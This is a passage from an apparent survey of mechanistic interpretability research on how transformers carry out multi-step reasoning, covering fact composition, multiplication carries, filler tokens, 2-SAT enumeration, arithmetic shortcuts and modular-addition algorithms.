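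He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that sharing weights does not make a new fact usable at every step. They taught 2,000 further facts to trained weight-sharing networks. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a question but not as the second, even though they had found the right bridge entity. This is puzzling if the second lookup needs only access to the fact.

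They also question what grokking contributes. When they added training questions that used the isolated facts in both steps, their network generalised within 300,000 steps instead of about a million, and it appeared to follow the same path. They conclude that grokking gradually brings less practised facts into an existing path. A network given extra training questions only for the second step also showed a late jump in accuracy, but they could not find the bridge entity in it with the logit lens. The network later memorised new facts but could not combine them. A late jump alone therefore does not prove that a network has learned the two-step circuit.

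### A readable bridge in the wrong form

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, offer a possible explanation for failures at the second step. They used two separate sets of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts per set and the same 50 relations in both. All 10,000 two-hop training questions came from the first set. A looped transformer with two passes correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set but only 8.3% about the second.

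After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of nearly 1 in both sets. But the vector's cosine similarity to the entity's own token vector, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. The network had learned its facts with clean token vectors as input, but the second pass received a quite different vector.

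Fu and colleagues corrected this without any further training. Between the passes, they changed the vector *v* at the first relation's position to

(1 − *α*) *v* + *α* *e*

where *e* is the normalised token vector of the entity that the network itself ranked highest. With *α* = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With *α* at about 0.5, it was close to 100% on both sets. The second pass could evidently retrieve the fact once it received the bridge entity in a suitable form. The change also weakens everything else in the vector, so it is unclear whether the main problem was the direction or interference from other information. Fu and colleagues then built a similar correction into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which was nearly perfect on both sets after training.

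The ordinary looped network did much worse here than in Kohli and colleagues' experiments, and it is not clear why. Fu and colleagues point to their stricter test, in which no entity from the second set serves as a bridge during training. There were also only two training questions per practised fact, compared with 7.2, which could explain why even the first set was difficult.

Another remedy changes the training data rather than the architecture. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that ordinary training never requires a network to treat Michelle as an output and Michelle as an input as the same thing. They added examples in which the bridge entity is both the input and the correct output. In the simplest setting, several types of transformer trained only on single facts and these extra examples answered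 two-hop questions almost perfectly.

However, the transformers may have answered without doing two lookups. Lin and colleagues prove that a much simpler model, which only adds up scores from each input token, can also solve this setting. In that model, the token for Barack directly raises the score of 1964, and the relations only determine whether the output should be a person or a year. This works if each head entity has only one possible answer. With up to nine possible answers, accuracy fell in both the simple model and the transformers, which suggests that the transformers relied on a similar shortcut. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights improved the transformers' accuracy and brought the result of the first lookup closer to the bridge entity's own vector.

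### More than two facts

Longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on questions with up to four hops. The number of layers the networks needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

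The doubling that works for chains in the input is probably impractical for memorised facts. To combine the second and third steps before computing the first, a network would have to store their combined result for every possible bridge entity.

Kohli and colleagues trained a network on chains of up to 40 hops, and it did well even on 80, but it was using a shortcut. The last few relations in a chain often almost determined the answer, whatever came before. Patching activations on a 60-hop question showed that only those relations had much effect. The researchers then made each relation a permutation of the entities, so that it could never lead from two different entities to the same one and the shortcut no longer worked.

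On the new data, a network trained with eight loops learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, and it could answer some with up to 24 when it ran for more loops. Too many loops made the answers worse. Varying the number of loops during training reduced this problem, but running more than about 15 loops still did not help with longer questions.

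## Multiplication and filler tokens: results stored at earlier positions

Every digit in the product of two long numbers combines many smaller results, and a network has to keep these somewhere until it needs them. Take 347 × 586 = 203,342. Long multiplication adds the products of digit pairs column by column, from right to left:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
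|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7×8, 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 7×5, 4×8, 3×6 | 85 | 8 | 93 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4×5, 3×8 | 44 | 9 | 53 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If *s*ₖ is the sum of the products in column *k*, counting from 0 at the right, the running sum is

*ĉ*ₖ = *s*ₖ + ⌊*ĉ*ₖ₋₁ / 10⌋

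and the digit is the remainder of *ĉ*ₖ after division by 10. No product in the thousands column involves the 7 of 347. Yet changing the 7 to a 6 lowers the carry into that column from 9 to 8, which changes the thousands digit from 3 to 2. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 digit products.

The carries look like a chain of dependent steps, but a network doesn't have to work them out one at a time, because the running sum also equals

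*ĉ*ₖ = ⌊*s*ₖ + *s*ₖ₋₁/10 + *s*ₖ₋₂/100 + …⌋

For the thousands column, this gives 44 + 8.5 + 0.8 + 0.042 = 53.342, which rounds down to 53. So two stages are enough in principle, one to compute the products and one to take a weighted sum, as long as the sum is precise enough to round correctly.

### One network, two kinds of training

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. All numbers start with the units digit, so the network writes the answer in the direction the carries run. It can read back the digits it has written, but these are remainders and don't contain the carries.

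Ordinary training used only problems and their answers. The other method added written steps to the examples, such as 48 + 360 (408) for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until the network had to answer without them.

The network trained with gradual removal got all 1,000 test problems right after 13 passes through the training data. Even after 60 passes, the ordinary network got only about 1% right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The ordinary network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four digits in between.

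### Where the products are stored

In the successful network, layer 1 prepares the products at many positions in parallel. At every position late enough to see digits of both numbers, each layer 1 head attends to just two digits, one from each number. Its output is approximately

*αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*

where *A* and *B* are the two digits' vectors as the head copies them, and *α* is the share of attention on the first. This identifies the two digits but isn't yet their product. The MLP presumably does the multiplication, though Bai and colleagues do not trace that step.

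Layer 2 then collects the necessary products. To predict the hundreds digit, two of its heads attend to a few earlier positions. The table shows what three of these positions store, with the products from the example above.

| Position that layer 2 reads | Products available there |
|---|---|
| Units digit of the second number | 3×6 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | 4×8, 7×5 |
| Units digit of the answer | 4×6, 7×8 |

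These are five of the six products that can affect the hundreds digit. It is unclear where the network gets the sixth, 7×6, which matters much less. In the example, leaving it out would lower the running sum in the tens column from 84 to 80, and the carry would still be 8.

These positions serve the same purpose as the register tokens in the tree network.

### How good the evidence is

Bai and colleagues inferred the stored products from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. They do not report replacing these products with those from another problem, which should change the answer by a predictable amount.

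The researchers replaced one digit of a problem at random and measured how much the logits of each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for every combination of input digit and answer digit. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits they should depend on. In the ordinary network, some of these effects were missing. This is causal evidence about which input digits affect the answer, but it doesn't show where the intermediate results are stored.

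A linear probe predicted the running sum at each answer position from the activations after layer 2's attention but before its MLP. Its average error was much smaller in the successful network. But a small error doesn't prove that the carry is exact, since four products of single digits can add up to as much as 324 and the carry changes that sum only slightly.

The two networks also represent digits differently. In the successful one, the final vectors for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Six periodic functions of the digit explain 99% of the variance in these vectors and 84% of the variance in the digits' token vectors. The same six functions would explain about 56% of the variance in random values, so the 84% is less impressive than it looks. The ordinary network's final vectors show no obvious pattern.

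### Does the added objective confirm the diagnosis?

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because the network does not learn the long-range dependencies, the links between a middle digit and all the distant digits that affect it. To test this, they trained a linear readout on two of the layer 2 heads to predict the running sum at every answer position, and added its squared error to the training loss. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. Its attention patterns resembled those of the first successful network, but one head also attended to all the relevant digits at once.

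The experiment shows that the ordinary network had enough layers and that learning to compute the running sum is enough to get training unstuck. It is weaker evidence that long-range dependencies were the obstacle, because the added objective specifies which intermediate result to compute, and that would probably help whatever the difficulty was.

A simpler change, putting a space token between the digits, has since had a similar effect. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit multiplications, without written steps or an added objective. With the spaces, their best network got 89% of the problems right, and two other runs reached 80% and 78%. Without the spaces, a single run reached 1%. The spaces put the digits further apart without removing any dependencies, so distance alone is unlikely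 to be the main difficulty.

The network predicts each digit of the answer from the space before it and stores the carry there. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by patching activations between problems that had the same (or nearly the same) column sum but different carries. When they replaced only the vector at the space before the thousands digit, the predicted digit changed to the one implied by the other problem's carry in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other position after these layers had almost no effect.

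In the next column, the patch initially worked best at a different position, the space before the previously written digit. This network writes the highest digit first, so that digit depends on the same carry. The effect later moved to the column's own space. The patches can't distinguish the carry from the running sum, because the paired problems have matching column sums. They are still better evidence of storage at particular positions than Bai and colleagues provide.

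It is not clear why the spaces help. They may give each digit a position with no other task, simply provide more positions to compute in, or make the columns easier to align. Satariyan and colleagues propose separate tests for these explanations.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a single row, not from multiplication itself. He arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trains a small network that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. The network has 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of up to six bits, but it made no errors on test problems of up to 4,096 bits. However, the grid already contains the products that the transformer has to compute in layer 1, and the number of updates grows with the length of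 the numbers. The method avoids long distances by taking more steps, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do.

Large networks can succeed at multiplication where small ones fail. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that the language model Qwen3.5-397B, given ten examples in the prompt, gets 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right without writing out any steps.

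### Dots in place of written steps

The spaces in the multiplication network's input contain no information about the numbers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had already shown in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a small transformer can do useful computation at positions that contain only dots. At the time, such filler tokens did not help commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and it was unclear whether transformers could use them at all.

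"Let's Think Dot by Dot" mainly tests transformers on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three digit tuples in a list add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. In the list (0,1), (1,0), (7,3), (2,7), the last three do. One attention layer compares positions in pairs, so it can't easily check every triple. If dots follow the list, the network can use each dot's position to add one pair, such as (7,3) + (2,7) = (9,0). The next layer can then look for a third tuple that brings the sum to zero, here (1,0).

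Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on ten million lists. With lists of six tuples, it learned the task with or without dots. With lists of 12 tuples, it was 100% accurate with dots and 66% accurate without them, which is close to guessing. The version without dots did worse even though it made five times as many passes through the data.

In a second task, the network counts the pairs that add up to zero, but a code that appears only at the end of the input shifts all the digits. The causal mask prevents the positions in the list from using the code, much as the edge positions in the tree puzzle cannot use the goal. Here the filler was the list, repeated after the code. The best run was 93.6% accurate with filler, compared with 78.7% without it and 95.1% with written steps.

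To check what the dots contribute, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained 3SUM network, then retrained that layer with access to only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This roughly fits the proposed method, since there were 91 pairs per list and 184 dots. As a control, they repeated the test on an easier version that needs no dots, and 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. The dots therefore hold useful results in the hard version, but nobody checked that each one holds the sum of a pair.

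The network learned this method when half of its training examples had written pair sums in place of the dots. When it trained only on examples with dots, its accuracy on lists of 14 tuples stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The pair sums do not depend on one another, so the network can compute them in parallel at the dots. Written steps that depended on earlier results did not transfer to dots in eight of nine runs.

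Gradually removing written steps can also teach a network to use blank positions. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a version of this for parity, in which the written steps form a binary tree and training replaces them with blanks one level at a time. For *k* bits, this takes log₂ *k* stages.

### Pause tokens and image registers

In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues added such positions to the pretraining of language models by inserting pause tokens at random places in the text. They left these tokens out of the loss, so the model never had to predict a pause. Models pretrained this way improved on a range of benchmarks, but adding pauses only during fine-tuning had mixed results.

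The name "register" comes from image models, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some of these models used patches with little content for internal calculations, and the vectors there became unusually large. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues gave the models a few empty tokens, called registers, for this purpose. Adding four registers increases computation by less than 2%. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers as dedicated computational units that leave the image tokens undisturbed.

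Registers in vision transformers may not store many separate results, however. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a single constructed token could approximate the effect of four trained registers on the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. The paper suggests that the registers' main role is to hold large activations. By contrast, each register in the tree network stores a different piece of a path.

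### More width but no more depth

A filler token gives every layer another position to use, but it doesn't add a layer. Extra positions therefore help the model do many independent calculations in parallel, such as the pair sums, but they don't allow a longer chain of calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses an idealised transformer whose heads attend only to the best-matching positions. If the number of filler tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that also limits transformers without filler. The construction writes a problem as a logical formula. For *k* variables and an input of length *n*, it uses *n*ᵏ filler tokens, one for every combination of values. Written directly, 3SUM has three variables,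 so 12 tuples would need 1,728 filler tokens. Adding up pairs first would need only 66, one for each pair.

Going beyond TC⁰ takes looped layers or written steps, and written steps are the more powerful of the two under standard conjectures.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that transformers of limited width and numerical precision can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰, without filler tokens, but can compute all of AC⁰ with them. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

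*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reaches a less favourable result for parity, where the number of dots has to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, while the number of written steps grows only in proportion to that length. The two results are compatible because this proof assumes that each head reads a single position, so a head cannot count by averaging over many positions.

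### Filler tokens in large language models

Some large language models now benefit from filler tokens without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. For sums of two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the gains were only three and eight percentage points.

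In those sums, the logit lens showed the first number at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was missing, so the model had apparently recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues then replaced the keys and values at the filler positions with those from another question. When the two questions differed only in the first number, replacing all the filler positions moved the other question's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of next tokens. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable moved it up 65 places, while replacing the other 41 moved it up 12 places. This is good evidence that particular positions hold particular results. But the replacements rarely made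 the model give the other question's answer. In a simpler task with one recalled fact, it did so in only 13% of cases, so much of the information it used must also have been elsewhere.

Filler dots gave a large gain on equations, even though solving equations takes several dependent steps and filler adds no depth. The intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers with and without dots, but with dots they were spread over many positions. The model may therefore be making better use of its existing layers.

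A gain in accuracy does not prove that filler tokens store results. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but these depended on the model, the task and the choice of filler. Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication without examples in the prompt persisted even when the filler positions could not attend to the question. Those positions could not have held any part of the calculation, so the filler may have helped merely by shifting attention or changing other tokens' positions.

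## Reasoning tasks solved by enumeration or shortcuts

A network can solve a multi-step problem without working through its steps. If the problem is small enough, it can use enumeration, checking every possible solution at once. It can also rely on a shortcut, which *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes as a statistical correlation or surface heuristic that mimics reasoning. In their work on automata, Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any method that needs fewer layers than steps, even if it is always correct.

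### Satisfiability in two layers

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained a transformer on 2-SAT, a classic problem in logic. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of two statements to be true:

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true (T) and false (F) to the variables makes every clause true. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and five of them work here:

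| x₀, x₁, x₂ | x₀ or x₁ | x₁ or not x₂ | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | T | T | T |
| T, T, F | T | T | T |
| T, F, T | T | F | F |
| T, F, F | T | T | T |
| F, T, T | T | T | T |
| F, T, F | T | T | T |
| F, F, T | F | F | F |
| F, F, F | F | T | F |

Chained inference can also solve 2-SAT. If x₁ is false, the first clause forces x₀ to be true and the second forces x₂ to be false. In a longer formula, each of these results can force others. The formula is unsatisfiable if, for some variable, both values lead to a contradiction. Following these consequences amounts to finding paths in a directed graph, so the network could in principle have learned something like the methods from the graph tasks.

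Each training formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. Each prompt ends with a colon, after which the network has to output a token for either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The two-layer network classifies 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

Layer 1 parses the formula. At the second statement of each clause, its attention head attends mainly to the two statements of that clause, so this position represents the whole clause. Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights that, for every possible formula, most of the attention stays within the clause. The only exception is the first clause, where the rest goes to an uninformative opening parenthesis. In layer 2, the colon's position attends to these ten positions.

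The MLP in layer 2 then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. For example, one responds if the formula is true when x₃ is true and the other four variables are false. If none of the 34 is active, the network outputs "unsatisfiable".

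A neuron can check an assignment by looking for violated clauses, meaning those in which the assignment makes both statements false. Palumbo and colleagues show how attention and a single neuron could do this. In simplified form, with *v* for the number of violated clauses among the ten, the neuron's activation is

max(0, *c* − *M* · *v*/10)

where *c* is positive and *M* is so large that one violated clause switches the neuron off. None of the 32 assignments for five variables depends on the result of another, so a single layer can check them all. The real neurons are less tidy. Some respond to several assignments, and others stay off if a certain other assignment also satisfies the formula.

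Parsing takes up the first layer, which leaves hardly any depth for a chain of deductions. Palumbo and colleagues did not test whether a deeper network would learn to chain deductions. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs a transformer that reasons step by step but writes its steps out. The transformer follows DPLL, a standard search method that tries a value for a variable, derives the consequences and backtracks when they conflict.

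### Four axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues describe the network's computation as a three-step program. The program lists the clauses, computes a true-or-false value for each of the 34 neurons, and outputs "satisfiable" if any value is true. They also define how to translate between the program's symbols and the network's vectors. For example, a neuron counts as true if its activation is above 0.5.

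Their four axioms state what a valid interpretation must satisfy. "Equivalence" compares intermediate results, and "replaceability" checks whether the network's final answer stays the same when parts of the program replace parts of the network. Each has one version for a single component and another for the prefix, which is everything up to that point. The table shows upper estimates of the share of formulas that violate each axiom.

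| Axiom | What the test does | Clauses | Neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the program from the start and compares its result with the network's | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | Runs one program step on the network's own previous result | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces the network up to this point | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
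| Component replaceability | Replaces only this component | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 18.2% looks worse than it is because a violation requires only one wrong value among the 34. Such errors rarely change the answer, since several neurons often respond to the same formula.

The program behind these figures describes the neurons with small decision trees. In a simpler version, each neuron responds to any of a few assignments, with no exceptions. This version mispredicts the neurons' behavior for 30.9% of formulas, yet replacing the network's own computation with it changes only 0.3% of answers. Its neurons cover all 32 assignments, so it solves every five-variable formula correctly, and any correct solver would nearly always agree with a network that is 99.76% accurate. This shows that the output layer can use these neurons as proposed, but not that the network computes them that way. The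 responses of individual neurons are better evidence for enumeration.

The last step of the program is also an idealisation. When Palumbo and colleagues inserted the program's neuron values into the network, they had to set true neurons to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. With the lower value, up to 24.9% of answers changed. The real network often seems to need several moderately active neurons that add up, rather than a single one.

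The prefix versions of the axioms detect errors that build up from one step to the next. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in the program's first step with random ones, the prefix error for the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, while the component error stayed at 0.4%.

Unlike causal scrubbing, the equivalence axioms check intermediate results directly, but the outcome depends on which results count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock). One intermediate result matched perfectly when they ignored differences that didn't affect the answer, but never matched when they rounded the numbers to one decimal place.

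### Arithmetic with the premises in order

Whether a network learns to work step by step can depend on something as minor as the order of the premises. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained 12-layer transformers on problems such as

a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b; what is c?

Here a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Training problems had one to five steps. Lin and colleagues removed test problems that shared intermediate calculations with the training data, so that the network could not answer from memory.

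One network always received the equations in the order of calculation. It solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven.

Activation patching suggests that it calculates one result after another. When Lin and colleagues changed the first number, the effect appeared at the end of each equation in turn, at later positions in deeper layers. To find out what these positions hold, they compared two ways of changing a problem:

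| Problem | Value of d |
|---|---|
| Original: a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d | 15 |
| Same d: a=4+1, d=a+10, c=1+d | 15 |
| Different d: a=4+1, d=a+4, c=1+d | 9 |

Both changes affect *a*. If the network passes on only the value of *d*, vectors from the second problem should not affect the answer after the second equation, but vectors from the third still should. The experiment showed this pattern, which is good causal evidence that the network stores and reuses intermediate results.

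Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each position could attend. Each equation takes up six tokens, and with a window of six the network could no longer solve the problems at all. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation. The final positions in a five-step problem still could not attend directly to the first equation, so the information must have passed through the equations in between.

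This network's task is easier than it seems because the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous equation, so the network never has to look up a variable by name. It does calculate step by step, but it would presumably fail if the equations came in another order.

### Shuffled premises

Lin and colleagues trained another network with the equations in varying orders. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many equations subtract a variable, as in b=3−a. The table shows the results for test problems in forward order. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

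| Equations that subtract a variable | Three-step problems | Five-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 4% |
| 3 | not possible | 5% |
| 4 | not possible | 3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network adds up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it, and ignores the variables. In the example above, this gives 6+2−3+4 = 9, which is correct whatever the order of the equations. If the second equation is b=3−a instead, adding the numbers gives 6+2+3+4 = 15, but b is now −5, or 18 modulo 23, so the correct value of c is 22. Subtracting a reverses the sign of every number that went into it, so the network has to follow the chain to find those numbers.

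The network that learned to work step by step serves as a control. Its accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables, so having more of them does not in itself make an equation much harder.

A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems contain no subtracted variable. These problems account for most of the network's correct answers at that length. But the network must have learned more than the shortcut of chaining numbers, because it correctly solves 83% of three-step problems with one subtracted variable, where chaining numbers alone would almost always fail.

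The claim is even weaker for larger networks. A 24-layer network that started from pretrained GPT-2 weights reached 97% on five-step problems with three subtracted variables in forward order, but only 5% on those with four. Doubling the number of problem templates raised accuracy on the four-variable problems to 25%, and a further tenfold increase in five-step templates raised it to 47%. Lin and colleagues say that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. However, only about one in 256 five-step training problems subtracts a variable in all four possible equations, so the training data may have included too few of them.

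The patching evidence for the shortcut comes from this pretrained network, not the one in the table. On three-step problems without subtracted variables, patching affected the answer only at the numbers and the output position, as expected if the network chains the numbers. When a variable was subtracted, patching at its position also affected the answer. The network apparently looks up a variable when adding the numbers is not enough.

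### Computed values and copies

A linear probe would be a weaker way to tell these methods apart. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that copies of the input tokens leave traces at later positions, so a probe that seems to find an intermediate result may instead be detecting the input numbers used to compute that result.

One of Merin's tests compares problems that differ only in their operation. If a network has computed an intermediate result, its activations should favour a+b when the problem requires the sum and a−b when it requires the difference. Another test replaces the supposed result with one from a different problem but leaves the copied inputs unchanged. In small transformers trained from scratch, this replacement test detected a value that the network had not written out but used eight tokens later. The operation test also gave a positive result at positions where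 the value was present but unused, so it cannot by itself show that the network uses a value.

### When enumeration is a real solution

The 2-SAT network's method is a legitimate algorithm, because checking all 32 assignments gives the right answer for every five-variable formula, whatever the distribution of the training data. But each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Ten variables would have 1,024, twice the number of neurons in the MLP. Chained inference would handle more variables with far less width, but it runs out of layers on long chains. Every method in a fixed network has some limit on problem size. Number-chaining, however, gives wrong answers even to problems no larger than those in training.

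Network size is therefore part of the explanation. The 2-SAT network was shallow and wide, and its task had few possible solutions, which made enumeration easy and a long chain of steps nearly impossible. But the arithmetic network had the same number of layers in both conditions and learned to work step by step in only one, so depth alone can't explain the difference.

The training data determine how often a shortcut works and how hard the alternative is to learn. Varied data can make a shortcut less useful, as balanced graphs did for search. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that the variety of distances to the earlier token affects whether a transformer learns an induction head or a shortcut. If that distance never changed, a network could copy from a fixed relative position without matching tokens.

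In the arithmetic task, more variety had the opposite effect. With the equations shuffled, the network had to look up names to calculate step by step, but it could still add up the numbers as easily as before. Varied data seem to help when they stop the shortcut from working, but can do harm when they mainly make the proper method harder.

Shortcuts can fail even on problems that require no chain. The graph-connectivity networks of Ye and colleagues also failed on nearly every graph made of two separate groups of ten vertices, with every vertex joined to all others in its group, and adding layers did not help. All connected vertices in such a graph are direct neighbours, so the network could have read the answer from its input. But the shortcut predicts connections between the groups because every vertex has many neighbours.

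A shortcut may also coexist with a proper algorithm, as the tree network's one-step heuristic does, or come before it in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to find a variable's value by following up to four assignments, with irrelevant chains mixed in. The network first guessed at random among the numbers, then used the shortcut of favouring assignments near the start of the program, and only later learned to follow the chain.

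## Evidence from other training runs and from pretrained language models

Most of the mechanisms described so far were found in a single trained network or a handful of them. Another training run might produce a different mechanism, and a language model trained on ordinary text is even less likely to use the same one. The standard example of such variation comes from modular addition, a simpler task.

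### Two ways to add hours

Earlier research had found that small transformers add modular numbers with the Clock algorithm, which places the numbers evenly around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and attention makes this possible.

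Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another method in networks with a similar design. The Pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line that the midpoint is on.

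The two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* slightly different logits. With *w* for the angle between neighbouring numbers, they are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in Pizza shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. For 5 and 11, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the factor is 0, so the network can't determine which line the midpoint is on. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A network that added numbers modulo 59 got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles.

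The factor also distinguishes the algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the main circles of this network one at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with nearly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention learned Clock. Wider networks switched to Clock only when attention could depend more on the input. The researchers also report that networks of the same design learned different solutions from different starting weights.

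Many networks used neither Clock nor Pizza, which both require the numbers to be arranged in circles. By a strict criterion, 34% of one-layer transformers arranged them this way, as did 10% of those with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. One group of neurons in a Pizza network responds in a pattern that repeats every 59/15, or roughly four, numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. The group narrows the answer down to about every fourth number, and groups with other spacings narrow it further. The paper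 likens this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

Whether retraining gives "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The more abstract account covers both kinds of network, but to predict which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong, we still need to know whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

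### Retraining on multi-step tasks

Retraining also changed part of the solution in Li and colleagues' permutation networks, whose task has more dependent steps than modular addition, which has hardly any. They tried up to 12 orders of the training data, and the order alone could determine whether a network computed parity first. Whether or not they computed parity first, the networks still seemed to combine neighbouring blocks of steps.

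The evidence is weaker for the tree puzzle. Brinkmann and colleagues trained several more networks with six layers and one head per layer. Based on the attention patterns, they suspect that these networks also learned something like register tokens, though not in exactly the same way. They present this as speculation, without the probing and patching results they have for the main network.

Networks trained on other tasks also resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. Two of Saparov and colleagues' graph-search networks seemed to merge reachable sets, but in different directions in some layers. Researchers could read the bridge entity at a different depth in each of two eight-layer networks that different groups had trained on the same kind of artificial facts.

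### Measuring what stays the same

Systematic comparisons of training runs have mostly used simpler tasks or ordinary text. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) argues that researchers should look for what independently trained networks have in common. Schiffman's method finds directions in which a network's activations both vary and affect the output, then checks that the network works with only these directions and fails without them.

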